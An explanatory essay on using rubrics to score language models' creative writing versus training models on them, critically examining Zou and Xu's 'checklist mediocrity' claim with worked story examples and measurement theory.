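# Rubrics as training targets and as measuring instruments: why training on checklists can make creative writing uniform

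## What a rubric is and the two uses made of it

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, talks and science projects, and in the past few years AI developers have used them to grade what language models write. A rubric can also serve as a target for whoever produces the work, and since 2025 developers have been training language models to earn high rubric scores. In *QUIET*, which tests language models on unfinished stories, Zou and Xu (2026) argue that rubrics make creative writing mediocre when they guide the writer. They don't extend this criticism to rubrics that only score the result.

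James Popham, an education researcher at UCLA, described three parts of a school rubric in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), an article for teachers. A rubric has criteria (for a composition, these might be organization, mechanics, word choice and supporting detail), a description of each level of quality on each criterion, and a scoring strategy. The criteria can carry equal or unequal weights. A scorer can judge them one by one or make a single holistic judgment of them all together.

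Rubrics for language models are usually simpler. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the rubric is a checklist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls such rubrics "atomic", meaning that the scorer decides only whether a piece has a property, not to what degree.

### Scoring a story

Suppose a teacher asks a class for a thousand-word short story and marks each one against five criteria, each with a weight, a number for how much it counts.

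One student hands in a story without any dialogue. It follows Marta, a retired ferry pilot who wants to cross the strait once more before a new bridge replaces the ferries. The harbour office has taken her licence, but she goes out anyway at night, smelling diesel and feeling the cold rail under her hands, until fog forces her back. In the morning she gives her keys to the man who will drive the first bus across the bridge.

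| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The main character wants something specific | 3 | Yes |
| Something stands in the character's way | 3 | Yes |
| The character's situation or outlook has changed by the end | 2 | Yes |
| The story draws on at least two senses besides sight | 1 | Yes |
| A line of dialogue reveals something the narration leaves out | 1 | No |

The judge gives the verdicts in the last column. Here the judge is the teacher, but it could also be a language model. Aggregation is the rule that turns the verdicts into one score. The most common rule is a weighted sum, which adds up the weights of the criteria the story meets and divides by the total weight. Marta's story earns 9 points out of 10, or 0.9. With equal weights it would earn 4 out of 5, or 0.8, so the choice of weights reflects an opinion about what matters in fiction. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026),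 a paper on training models with rubrics, uses the same arithmetic, with a language model as the judge.

This uses the rubric as a measuring instrument. The story was finished before anyone scored it, so the scoring did not change it.

### The same rubric as a target

If the teacher hands out the list before anyone starts writing, the student with the silent ferry pilot can give her a sharp exchange with the harbour clerk and earn the last point. This is generation-side use, which teachers have long practised on purpose. ASCD's *Understanding Rubrics* recommends rubrics for both teaching and assessment because they show students how to meet a teacher's expectations. In *The Trouble with Rubrics*, Kohn distinguishes between the two uses much as Zou and Xu do. Kohn can imagine a teacher profitably consulting a rubric while planning a unit, but says "all bets are off" once students have to use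 one to guide their work.

The same rubric can be a measuring instrument or a training target, depending on how it is used. A teacher who marks a draft against a rubric and files the mark has measured the writing. If the teacher returns the marked draft and asks for a revision, the rubric has begun to shape the writing.

A developer can use a rubric to steer a language model in three ways. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses all three in one writing system. Its rubrics have a scale for each quality, with a description of each level.

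The simplest way to guide a model with a rubric is to put the rubric in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues attach it to the user's request, so the model has the criteria before it starts writing. This doesn't require changing the model. For new requests, a small separate model writes the rubric, so the user never has to supply one.

A rubric can also select training examples. For each of 15,000 writing requests, Zhao and colleagues had a larger model produce five drafts, scored them against that request's rubric, and kept the best one. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the selected drafts, a procedure called supervised fine-tuning. Under the ferry rubric, a draft without dialogue would lose to an otherwise equal draft with it, so the smaller model would not be trained on the version without dialogue. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, also discarded any request for which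 no draft answer cleared a minimum score.

The third route is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one request, and a judge gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become slightly more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones slightly less. This cycle repeats many times. No one has to supply a correct answer. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning the probabilities it assigns to everything it might write.

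*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write 16 answers to each prompt and another to judge them. If the same method were used with the ferry rubric, and ten of the 16 stories met every criterion while six lacked only the telling line of dialogue, the ten would score 1.0 and the six 0.9. From that difference alone, the training program would raise the probability of whatever the ten stories contain, including the dialogue.

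All three routes can raise scores on writing tests. Zhao and colleagues started with a small model that scored 0.681 on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests judged by a specially trained model. Fine-tuning without rubrics in the prompt raised the score to 0.725. Fine-tuning with rubrics, used both in the prompt and for selection, raised it to 0.816, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 0.863. On literary and artistic requests, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.66, 0.77 and 0.84 over the same steps. The quality of the rubrics mattered a good deal. When a model wrote each rubric in a single pass, fine-tuning with rubrics scored 0.719, slightly below fine-tuning without them. Four human experts, using the same criteria as the automatic judges, also preferred the trained model to the original, by 0.708 to 0.546.

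Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning beats selection across their tests, but their larger model is an exception in creative writing. Selection alone raised its score on a creative-writing benchmark from 36.0 to 66.9, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 62.9. Using the two in sequence raised it to 70.4.

### From school marking to training rewards

The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red. Medieval monks began each major section of a copied book with a large red letter, and "rubric" came to mean a section heading. According to Popham's ASCD article, measurement specialists who scored student compositions began using the word for their scoring rules a couple of decades before 1997. These rubrics were for tasks in which a student has to construct something. A multiple-choice test doesn't need one because it has an answer key.

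Language models brought the same problem back. Older automatic metrics scored a model's output by its similarity to a reference answer, which makes little sense for a task with many good answers. According to Wolfe's overview for practitioners, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, developers then began asking a strong language model to judge outputs, with a short general instruction. Such judges have known biases, such as favoring longer answers, and developers found that more detailed instructions made the verdicts more reliable. The instructions grew into lists of separate criteria, often with a new list for every prompt. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues.

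Up to this point, rubrics for models were mostly measuring instruments, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces their use in training back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback on answers according to a fixed set of written principles. Developers came to want rubric rewards on a large scale after reinforcement learning succeeded in mathematics and programming. In those fields a computer program can compare a result with the known answer or run the code against tests, so the reward is easy to compute and hard to fool. A short story has no known answer or tests. Developers could instead use a reward model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, but Gunjal and colleagues object that it needs a great many comparisons and tends to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.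 Rubrics promised a compromise between these two kinds of reward, with a readable reason for each score and a way to decide which qualities should count.

Gunjal and colleagues published their method for medicine and science in July 2025. A language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In one experiment, the researchers took rubrics that physicians had written to evaluate models in HealthBench and used them as training rewards on about 3,500 prompts. They then tested the trained model on 1,000 other prompts. It scored 34.8 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for a model trained on a judge's ratings of each answer from 1 to 10.

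Within weeks, researchers were also using rubrics to train models on creative work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a model partly on open-ended creative tasks, using the criteria to choose data, set rewards and evaluate results. One of their rubrics describes a plain narrative style, with understated emotion, short sentences and concrete sensory detail, and penalizes anything formulaic. So at least some developers were using rubrics to remove the stock voice that people associate with AI writing. By January 2026, Li and colleagues had collected about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Writing tasks made up 16 percent of the collection and averaged over 30 criteria each.

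### Mediocrity and uniformity

Complaints about AI fiction tend to confuse two faults, uniformity and mediocrity. Uniformity is close resemblance among many pieces, whatever the quality of each. Suppose a hundred competent stories all open with a woman at a kitchen window, watching the rain, and in each she wants something, something prevents it, and she changes. A reader who came across one of them would have no cause to complain, but an editor who received all hundred would. Mediocrity is weakness in a single piece, and a reader can judge it without comparing that piece with others. Mediocre stories need not be uniform, since a heist with no obstacle and a sermon about recycling can have nothing in common except that they are weak.

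A rubric with good criteria can catch a weak story, but it can also miss one, because a story can meet all five criteria and still be dull. *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024) includes a rule of thumb from Grant Wiggins, a specialist in school assessment, that the criteria are wrong if a student can score high on every one and still do the task badly. Zou and Xu give an example of writers following every rule and producing ordinary work. A collaborator gave 135 writing enthusiasts a mystery story with 36 blanks and constraints on how to fill them. A hundred gave up partway, four produced something surprising, and the other 31 met every constraint with the most obvious choices, such as amnesia for the hero's brain abnormality and detective for the hero's job. The sorting was informal, without a common scoring scheme.

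Better criteria will not solve the problem of a hundred stories that all open with a kitchen window, because the judge scores each story without seeing the others. Story 57 gets the same score whether its opening is unique or shared by the other ninety-nine. Averaging the scores does not reveal the repetition either. If someone replaced all hundred stories with copies of the highest-scoring one, the average would rise or stay the same. A sixth criterion requiring an original opening would be of limited use, because the judge could compare the opening with familiar clichés but not with the other stories.

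Detecting uniformity requires comparing pieces with each other. Zou and Xu do a version of this by having 12 language models fill in blanks in the same mystery story. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar meanings placed close together, and the "surprise" score is the answer's distance from the average of all twelve. A model can score high on surprise while meeting the story's constraints poorly. GPT-3.5-turbo, by far the oldest model in the test, met the constraints least well (0.538 on a scale from 0 to 1) but had the second-highest surprise score, 0.720. Claude Opus 4.6 met them much better, at 0.757, and had a lower surprise score, 0.589. Zou and Xu caution that the old model's distance partly reflects its age and should not count as creativity. Their measure also compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how much a single model repeats itself from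 one story to the next.

The WritingBench gains also don't show whether the model's stories grew more alike or more varied during training. Zhao and colleagues' model rose from 0.64 to 0.84 on literary requests, but the benchmark's judge scored only one response to each request, so the score would not have reflected such a change.

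## The claim that rubrics in training produce mediocre creative work

In a short clarification near the end of *QUIET*, Zou and Xu say that breaking quality into weighted dimensions to train a model or guide its writing produces "checklist-style creative mediocrity". They had a practical reason to distinguish this from scoring finished text, because they plan to use a rubric that way themselves. The next version of their test would split each of the mystery story's constraints into two to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object could record information. Language models would answer these questions, 56 in all, about finished text. Zou and Xu see no harm in this because the rubric only scores work that already exists. They also concede that rubrics suit highly standardized tasks. They cite Samuel Messick, a theorist of educational testing, for the distinction between the two uses,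 but no experiment.

The distinction between training with rubrics and measuring with them fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. The introduction lists rubric scoring as one of three flawed ways to evaluate a model's creative ability, which is a use of rubrics for measurement. Zou and Xu distrust rubrics because of their theory of what makes writing good and their objection to adding up scores, and it isn't obvious that either reason applies only to training.

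### Calibrated surprise

Zou and Xu define the quality of a creative choice as mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

X is a choice the writer makes, such as what a character does next. Y is everything that choice has to fit, including the character's psychology, cause and effect, tone and theme. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) group these constraints under the author's intention, the audience's expectations and the logic of reality. H(X) is the entropy of the choice, or a reader's uncertainty about it without knowing the constraints. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the reader knows them. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a reader starts with 16 equally likely possibilities (4 bits) and the constraints leave two equally likely ones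 (1 bit), the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|Y), is 3 bits.

Zou and Xu regard "calibrated surprise" as the mark of good creative work. A choice X has this quality when H(X) is high, so that few readers would have guessed it beforehand, and H(X|Y) is close to zero, so that the constraints Y almost determine it.

Both entropies are averages over all the choices a writer might make, so they don't measure any single choice. The usual version for a single choice counts how many times its probability doubles once the reader knows the constraints. The following example uses invented probabilities and is set on the morning after Marta, the retired ferry pilot, turns back in the fog.

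| What Marta does | Probability without the story | Probability given the story | Bits | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her keys to the first bus driver | 1/1024 | 1/2 | 9 | Calibrated and surprising |
| Looks out over the water | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | Calibrated but unsurprising |
| Recites the periodic table | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 0 | Surprising but uncalibrated |
| Gets her licence back with an apology | 1/8 | 1/128 | −4 | Neither |

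Looking out over the water is an example of what Zou and Xu call "mediocre correctness", the answer anyone could have written. The periodic table is an example of nonsense. Zou and Xu don't discuss cases like the returned licence, a cliché that doesn't suit the story. Real slush piles contain plenty of these, but the formula has no place for them. Knowing the constraints never raises uncertainty on average, so when H(X) is low, H(X|Y) must be low too.

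The theory plausibly explains how a checklist could lead to dull work. A checklist covers only part of Y. Thousands of stories would meet the five criteria for Marta's story, and a writer who cares about nothing else will probably write the first one that comes to mind.

But on this account, the harm comes from what the checklist omits, not from what it asks for. Zou and Xu rely on a theorem that extra information never increases entropy on average, and conclude that adding relevant information can't make a model's choices less definite. A sensible criterion is relevant information, so by this reasoning a writer with a checklist should do at least as well as a writer without one. Rubric training could make the writing worse only if it led the model to neglect other constraints it used to follow. That may well happen, but the theory doesn't explain why it would.

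Zou and Xu also make the bolder claim that calibration automatically produces surprise. If each of four constraints allows a fifth of the possible choices, only 0.16 percent meet all four. They argue that any choice that does must have been improbable to begin with, so H(X) rises as constraints accumulate.

Adding constraints doesn't change H(X), which is by definition the uncertainty before anyone considers them. A choice that survives the constraints can also be probable, because the 0.16 percent is a share of the candidates, and some candidates are much likelier than others. If nearly every reader expects Marta to look out over the water, and nothing else fits the story, then her doing so is perfectly calibrated but dull. Zou and Xu would answer that a dull choice shows some constraint was missing, because the full set of constraints rules out mediocrity. This makes the claim true by definition,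 since any dull choice that meets every listed constraint is taken as proof that the list was too short.

Zou and Xu's test doesn't rely on the claim. *QUIET* multiplies an answer's score for meeting the constraints by one plus its surprise score, and they report that the two scores carry independent information. If calibration supplied surprise, there would be little reason to score surprise separately. They could reply that the test's 20 constraints are far from the full set, but any list a person could write would also fall far short of it.

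The theory is less helpful on uniformity. Suppose an ideal writer receives a fixed set of constraints, Y, and H(X|Y) is nearly zero. The writer will then make nearly the same choices every time someone asks for the story, though each copy may be excellent. Different authors can avoid this because Y includes the author's intention, which varies between them, but a single model answering a single prompt can't, unless something changes its constraints between attempts.

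Some variety could enter early in a story, before the writer has settled much. In the mystery story, the opening blanks determine what is wrong with the hero's brain, and everything later has to agree with that, so two writers who fill them differently will end up with very different stories. But Zou and Xu hold that quality improves as H(X|Y) falls, which implies that a better writer would reduce even this early variety. Their theory therefore gives no grounds for criticizing a rubric-trained model's stories for being alike, though one could still criticize them for being ordinary.

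### What a weighted sum leaves out

*Creative Quality Alignment*, by Zou and Xu, makes the fullest objection to adding up scores, and names the training method of Gunjal and colleagues as an industrial example of this practice. Zou and Xu argue that in fiction, the dimensions a rubric scores separately depend on one another. A character's psychology shapes the plot, the plot limits the tone, and the tone affects what the theme can be. A weighted sum leaves out these interactions, whatever the weights are.

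They are right about the sum. Suppose Marta's story works when its narration and ending are both restrained or both comic, but fails when one is restrained and the other comic. A good reader gives the matching versions 10 points and the mismatched ones 2. No weights on the two yes-or-no criteria "the narration is restrained" and "the ending is restrained" can reproduce those scores, even if every story also gets a fixed number of points. In a weighted sum, the score for meeting both criteria plus the score for meeting neither must equal the sum of the two scores for meeting just one. Here the matching versions add up to 20 and the mismatched ones to 4.

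Zou and Xu wrongly say that a weighted sum assumes the dimensions are independent. Independence concerns how often qualities occur together, which doesn't determine whether their scores can be added. Desires and obstacles may tend to turn up in the same stories, and a teacher can still give points for each. Zou and Xu express the supposed assumption as a product of probabilities, one for each dimension. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so it would be comparable to a rubric's total if rubric scores were log-probabilities, but a judge's verdict that a story has an obstacle is not a log-probability.

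A rubric can also account for interactions between parts of a story. A criterion could be "the narration and the ending suit each other", which a judge who has read the whole story can mark yes or no. One constraint in *QUIET*, for example, requires the hero's job to have a causal connection to the brain abnormality. A criterion could also be entirely holistic, such as "the story works".

Developers can also change how they combine scores on the criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes nonlinear rules as common, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes one that gives credit for a group of criteria only if an answer meets them all. Gunjal and colleagues, whose method Zou and Xu single out, tried both a weighted sum and a version in which the judge saw all the criteria and gave one mark out of ten. The single mark produced the best results overall,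 while they found that fixed weighted sums gave more control but could be brittle. That lends some support to Zou and Xu's preference for holistic judgment, but the judge still had the rubric, and the tasks were in medicine and science.

Zou and Xu's own scoring has some of the same fault. Multiplying by surprise captures an interaction, since a surprising answer that ignores the constraints earns nothing. But they take a plain average of the constraint verdicts within each of the story's seven groups of blanks, then add up the seven group scores. They also designed a check on whether later answers agree with earlier ones, but left it out of the published total.

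Even when a sum of rubric scores misses how a story's qualities interact, mediocrity doesn't follow from that alone, because a cruder score can still rank better stories above worse ones. *QUIET* cites *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that raters agree much less about creative quality than about factual tasks. But *FLASK*'s main comparison is evidence against the idea that splitting quality into parts does harm. People and language models scored four systems' answers to 200 instructions. When GPT-4 judged each relevant skill separately, its scores had a correlation of 0.680 with the human scores, compared with 0.641 when it gave a single overall score. However, none of the 12 skills was creative quality, and the nearest was "insightfulness", so the result is weak evidence about fiction either way.

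The objection also applies to the test Zou and Xu plan. If adding up separate verdicts destroys what matters in a story, it does so when scoring finished stories too, so their 56 questions would have the same problem. The arithmetic alone can't explain why training in particular is harmful. For that, they would need to show that a model trained to raise its score moves toward stories that the score overrates.

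### A failed scheme for annotators

Part of Zou and Xu's distrust of rubrics comes from experience. Early in their project, they built a tree of criteria for annotating fiction, with six top-level dimensions that each split into two or three smaller ones, some of which split again. Annotators had to work through the branches to score every decision point in a story.

The scheme failed because annotators could judge that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but couldn't say which branch of the tree was responsible. Forcing them to answer distorted their original judgment. Zou and Xu replaced the tree with recorded conversations in which an expert explains a judgment in ordinary speech, including any qualifications and changes of mind.

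Zou and Xu deny that the tree was just too big. They say that five dimensions, or even three, would have failed in the same way if annotators had to report on each one. They support this with the argument about interactions, not with a test of a smaller scheme, and they give no figures for how often annotators disagreed or got stuck. Annotators had to give at least a dozen second-level scores for every decision, so some may just have been tired. They were also scoring stories, not writing them, so any evidence here against rubrics is evidence against using them as measuring instruments, which Zou and Xu defend elsewhere.

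Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, make a similar complaint about companies that hire many annotators to produce training data under detailed rules. Drawing on public interviews and practitioners' accounts, they describe workers who had to fit fictional characters into 20 or 30 fixed labels, such as "scheming" or "doormat", and cut long chapter outlines to 350 characters. Within months, some workers could no longer recognize AI-sounding prose, and their own writing had got worse.

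These accounts are closer to generation-side use, because the rules shaped what people wrote. But they are anecdotes, and they don't separate the effect of a rubric from other possible causes. A tight character limit can ruin an outline even without a rubric. So can managers who know little about fiction, whom Zou and Xu also blame, or an exhausting routine of submission, rejection and rewriting.

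### The experiments

To test the formula, Zou and Xu took 20 passages of fiction, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English, and had an experienced writer on their team write a blander version of each. In a scene by Stephen King, a woman's "bolt of fright" at the thought of going onstage became slight tiredness. They then used a 7-billion-parameter language model to calculate how predictable each version was, alone and after the preceding part of the story. The difference between the two results, an estimate of mutual information, was larger for the original in all 20 pairs. It averaged 0.689 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) for the originals and 0.320 for the bland versions.

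This is decent evidence that good passages are more closely tied to their context, though the writer set out to loosen those ties when making the bland versions. It doesn't support the other half of the theory, because without the preceding text, the original was less surprising than the bland version in 10 of the 20 pairs. The experiment also didn't test rubrics, since the writer made the bland versions by feel, without a list of criteria.

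The 31 writing enthusiasts who completed the mystery story with obvious choices don't settle the question either. Their stories show that writing can follow the constraints and still be dull. But without a second group who wrote more freely, we can't tell whether the constraints caused the dullness or whether the enthusiasts would have written about amnesiac detectives anyway.

*Creative Quality Alignment* does report training a model. A base model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate about 100 examples of expert reasoning about fiction. The examples came from the recorded conversations, in which Zou asks the questions and Xu is the expert. Training made 12 passes through the data and took less than six minutes.

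Zou and Xu's main test used 20 literary questions, each with a better and a worse option for the same decision in a story. They estimated the mutual information between each option and its constraints, then subtracted the worse option's estimate from the better one's. After five passes, the average difference had grown from 14.37 to 23.94 (p = 0.041). If training made no difference, a result at least this favorable would occur about 4 percent of the time. They found no significant change on 20 factual questions.

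The p-value of 0.041 makes the result look stronger than it is. Zou and Xu ran the test at seven points during training and chose the fifth pass because the result looked best there. The p-value was 0.049 after four passes and between 0.06 and 0.27 at the other five points. The most cautious correction for seven attempts multiplies 0.041 by seven, which gives 0.29. That overcorrects, because the seven results come from one training run and the same 20 questions, but 0.041 is still too low. The lead on literary questions was larger than before training at all seven points, so the training may well have had an effect, but 20 questions from Zou and Xu's own benchmark are limited evidence.

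As an outside check, Zou and Xu compared the probabilities the model gave to 20 passages from published literary works before and after training. They reasoned that a rise would mean the model had become more likely to produce something close to good published writing. The average log-probability per token fell by 0.813, from −2.890 to −3.703. It also fell on news and popular science, by 0.670 overall.

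Zou and Xu's explanation is that training made text like the model's examples more probable and other text less probable, while improving its ability to tell better options from worse ones. This is reasonable, and the two measures can certainly move in different directions. But if the explanation is correct, their alternative to rubrics narrowed the range of text the model was likely to produce. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that H(X), the spread of choices before any constraints apply, stayed largely unchanged. They did not measure how varied the model's stories were before or after training.

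They also report no evaluation of stories written by the trained model. They left this out because the style of the training examples has a strong "template effect" on what the model writes, so a reader couldn't tell better judgment from imitation. They argue that the omission does no harm because a language model uses the same probabilities to assess text and to generate it, so a model that assesses fiction better must also write it better.

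Training does make the model better at distinguishing good options from bad ones, but it doesn't follow that the model will write the good ones. Suppose the model gives a good option and a bad option a probability of 0.1 percent each, and nearly all the rest goes to a cliché that isn't in the test. If training raises the good option to 0.2 percent and lowers the bad one to 0.05 percent, the model distinguishes between them much better but will still almost always write the cliché.

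None of this work compares a model trained on a rubric with one trained some other way, a comparison needed to support the claim of "checklist-style creative mediocrity." *QUIET* tests 12 commercial models and trains none. *Creative Quality Alignment* compares its trained model only with the same model before training. An early plan for *BC Protocol* included a group of examples from crowdsourced annotation, the rule-driven practice that Zou and Xu criticize, but they dropped that group because they thought its limits were already established by argument.

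They instead edited about three hours of recorded conversation with the expert into 20 explanations, and compared these with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three language models scored both sets on five criteria. The spoken explanations scored much higher on naturalness, 4.80 to 1.30 on a five-point scale, but that criterion rewards hesitation and self-correction, which edited writing usually lacks. The written explanations scored higher on information density, 4.07 to 3.02.

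A direct test would train some copies of a model on rubric scores and others on holistic judgments of the same stories, then ask readers to rate the copies' writing without knowing which copy wrote what. To test for uniformity as well, readers would need many stories from each copy, all written from the same prompt.

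## What measurement theory says about scoring with a rubric and aiming at one

Without such a test, Zou and Xu's distinction between the two uses of rubrics depends on a citation. *QUIET* calls the uses "functionally entirely distinct in the measurement literature" and cites a 1994 article by Messick. The article doesn't draw this distinction, and Messick's theory of validity mostly conflicts with it. Other measurement theorists offer a strong argument for treating the two uses differently, but it leaves more to prove about rubrics for finished stories than Zou and Xu acknowledge.

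### What makes a score valid

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. This is hard to check for a test of anxiety or creativity, because no one can observe these qualities directly and compare them with the score. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct, an attribute that researchers suppose people have and that shows in their test performance.

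Cronbach and Meehl check a score by working out what else should be true if it reflects the construct. If a questionnaire measures how prone people are to anxiety, for example, high scorers should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, their friends should describe them as tense, and scores should have little to do with social class. They call this web of expected relationships a nomological network. Each finding that fits makes the interpretation more credible, but none proves it.

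A measure can become more trustworthy than the judgment people first checked it against. People judged heat by touch before they had thermometers, and they first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. The thermometers proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually explained why they worked. Zou and Xu treat an expert's holistic judgment as the standard that checklists fall short of. A rubric for fiction would first have to agree with good readers, but in principle people could later use it to correct those readers' judgments. No one has yet found a fixed reference point for literary quality, as melting points are for temperature, so for now good readers' judgment is the better standard.

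Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* identifies two ways a score can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. The rubric for Marta's story has this problem if it is meant to measure literary quality, since none of its five criteria concerns the prose. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the intended quality affects the score. If a judge more readily finds an obstacle in a long story than in a short one, some of the score reflects length. Messick applies these principles to any summary of what people do or make, including the quality of artistic products.

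Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, but scores on a creativity test correlate at 0.40 with scores on an arithmetic test. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the same test correlates at 0.60 with a better, though imperfect, measure of creativity, then tentatively, at least 36 percent is relevant. The relevant share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. Someone could do the same calculation for a fiction rubric, using story length in place of arithmetic scores.

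They also report a distinction that the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen drew between two effects of coaching. Coaching often raises test scores. If it also improves pupils' intellectual work in school, the higher scores are justified, but if pupils only get better at taking the test, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Giving a writer the rubric is a kind of coaching, so the result is evidence about the rubric. If scores rise but independent readers find the stories no better, the rubric is measuring something other than the quality of the stories, at least among writers who know what is on it.

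### What Messick's theory says about the two uses

Zou and Xu also cite Messick's 1994 article, *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, to argue against breaking a complex ability into separate items. They cite it again as a precedent for their plan to do much the same with each story constraint.

The article mainly contrasts task-driven with construct-driven assessment. In a task-driven assessment, a teacher starts with a performance worth watching, such as writing a short story, then decides how to score it. In a construct-driven one, the teacher starts with the construct, the ability that matters, then asks what behavior would reveal it and chooses the task and writes the rubric to fit. Messick preferred to start with the construct because it gives a reason for including one criterion and leaving out another.

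Both are ways of designing an assessment. With either one, a teacher could hand out the rubric before the class starts writing or withhold it until the stories are handed in. The contrast between them is therefore different from the contrast between scoring a story and telling someone how to write it.

Messick also did not oppose decomposition. In the 1994 article, he criticizes enthusiasts for realistic assessment who dismissed exercises in component skills, which he thought had a legitimate place in teaching. The 1995 article gives better support to a narrower point, Zou and Xu's complaint about weighted sums. Messick wanted the rule for combining scores to match how the underlying abilities combine, and he noted that an ordinary total lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Requiring a minimum in each skill might place students in courses that suit them better.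 But Messick was discussing how to score work, and Zou and Xu defend using rubrics for that purpose.

*QUIET* cites Messick on "consequential validity", but in 1995 he rejected the idea of a separate type of validity by that name. He held that the effects of using a score are part of the evidence about what the score means. A test is at fault for a bad effect if the effect happened because the test left out part of the construct or let in something irrelevant. But a sound test can also have bad effects, because it can reveal something unwelcome.

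Zou and Xu's theory, as far as it explains dull writing, attributes it to what the checklist leaves out, which is construct underrepresentation. So if rubric training makes stories mediocre for the reason they give, then under Messick's theory this also counts against the rubric's scores on finished stories. That objection would fail only if the mediocrity came from something else, such as a tight character limit.

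### Validating each use separately

Michael Kane, another theorist at Educational Testing Service, gives Zou and Xu more help. In his 2013 account of validation, a researcher writes out every step from a performance to the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, then checks each one. For the ferry rubric, the steps might be:

1. The judge's verdicts on the five criteria are correct.
2. Another competent judge would give much the same score.
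3. Stories with higher scores are generally better stories.
4. A model trained to raise its score will write better stories.

A teacher who only wants to grade finished work can stop at step 3. A developer also needs step 4, and evidence for the earlier steps doesn't establish it. Kane states more generally that validating an interpretation of a score doesn't validate a use of it, and that rejecting a use doesn't necessarily invalidate the interpretation. So a rubric could fail as a training target and still be a fair way to grade.

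The word "necessarily" matters because a failure at step 4 may be caused by a problem in an earlier step. Perhaps better stories scored higher only because the judge gave long stories higher scores, and training then produced longer stories. Kane also holds that negative consequences can make a use unacceptable, so in his view validation includes the effects of training.

Some theorists would reserve the word "validity" for what a score means and call the case for using it "justification". Shepard (2016) argues against this kind of narrower definition because people design tests for a purpose, so researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses, including unintended effects. Shepard thinks Messick caused some of the confusion with a matrix that separated interpretation from use and evidence from consequences, which encouraged people to treat closely connected questions as separate.

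The argument over the word doesn't affect rubrics much, since both sides would want evidence that a rubric suits each purpose. Measurement theory also distinguishes interpretation from use differently than Zou and Xu do. When they rank 12 language models by score, that counts as using the scores, even though no model learns from them.

### Symptoms and components of quality

Kane's argument shows that step 4 needs its own evidence but doesn't explain why a rubric might pass step 3 and fail step 4. The best explanation is causal.

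A thermometer reading depends on the temperature of the room, so it can be used to measure that temperature. Statisticians call this kind of measure an effect indicator, because the thing being measured causes it. Holding a match to the bulb raises the reading, but the room stays cold. Causal indicators work the other way round and contribute to the thing being measured. For example, a researcher might estimate how much stress people have been under by asking whether they have recently divorced, changed jobs or moved house. These events add to stress, but stress needn't have caused them.

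The sociologist H. M. Blalock described the difference in the 1960s, and it is still controversial. Bollen and Diamantopoulos call their 2017 article, *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, a minority report because most measurement models assume that indicators depend on the hidden quality.

The two kinds have different equations. Let q be a story's quality and x its score on one criterion. For an effect indicator:

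x = λq + e

Here λ is how strongly quality affects the score, and e covers everything else that affects it. A writer who raises x directly has changed e, and q stays where it was. For causal indicators:

q = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + z

Each γ is the contribution of one criterion, and z covers what the rubric leaves out. A writer who raises x₁ by one point and changes nothing else raises quality by γ₁.

A story in which Marta smells diesel and feels the cold rail under her hands meets the criterion "uses vivid sensory detail". These details could be a symptom of quality, because a writer who has imagined the boat closely will include them without trying, and will probably also get the fog right and know how a harbour clerk talks. In that case, adding the diesel to a story by a writer who hadn't imagined the scene closely wouldn't make the clerk's speech any more convincing. Or the details could be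 a component of quality, because the smell itself helps the reader imagine being on deck.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each write a story without knowing the criterion, and good readers judge 40 of the stories strong. Vivid detail appears in 32 of the strong stories and 12 of the weak ones. Everyone then revises to include it. If detail is only a symptom of quality, no story becomes stronger or weaker. If it is also a component of quality, adding it might make, say, a quarter of the 48 weak stories that lacked it strong.

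| Situation | Stories with vivid detail | Strong stories | Strong share of stories with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one aims at the criterion | 44 | 40 | 73% |
| Everyone does, and detail is only a symptom | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Everyone does, and detail is also a component | 100 | 52 | 52% |

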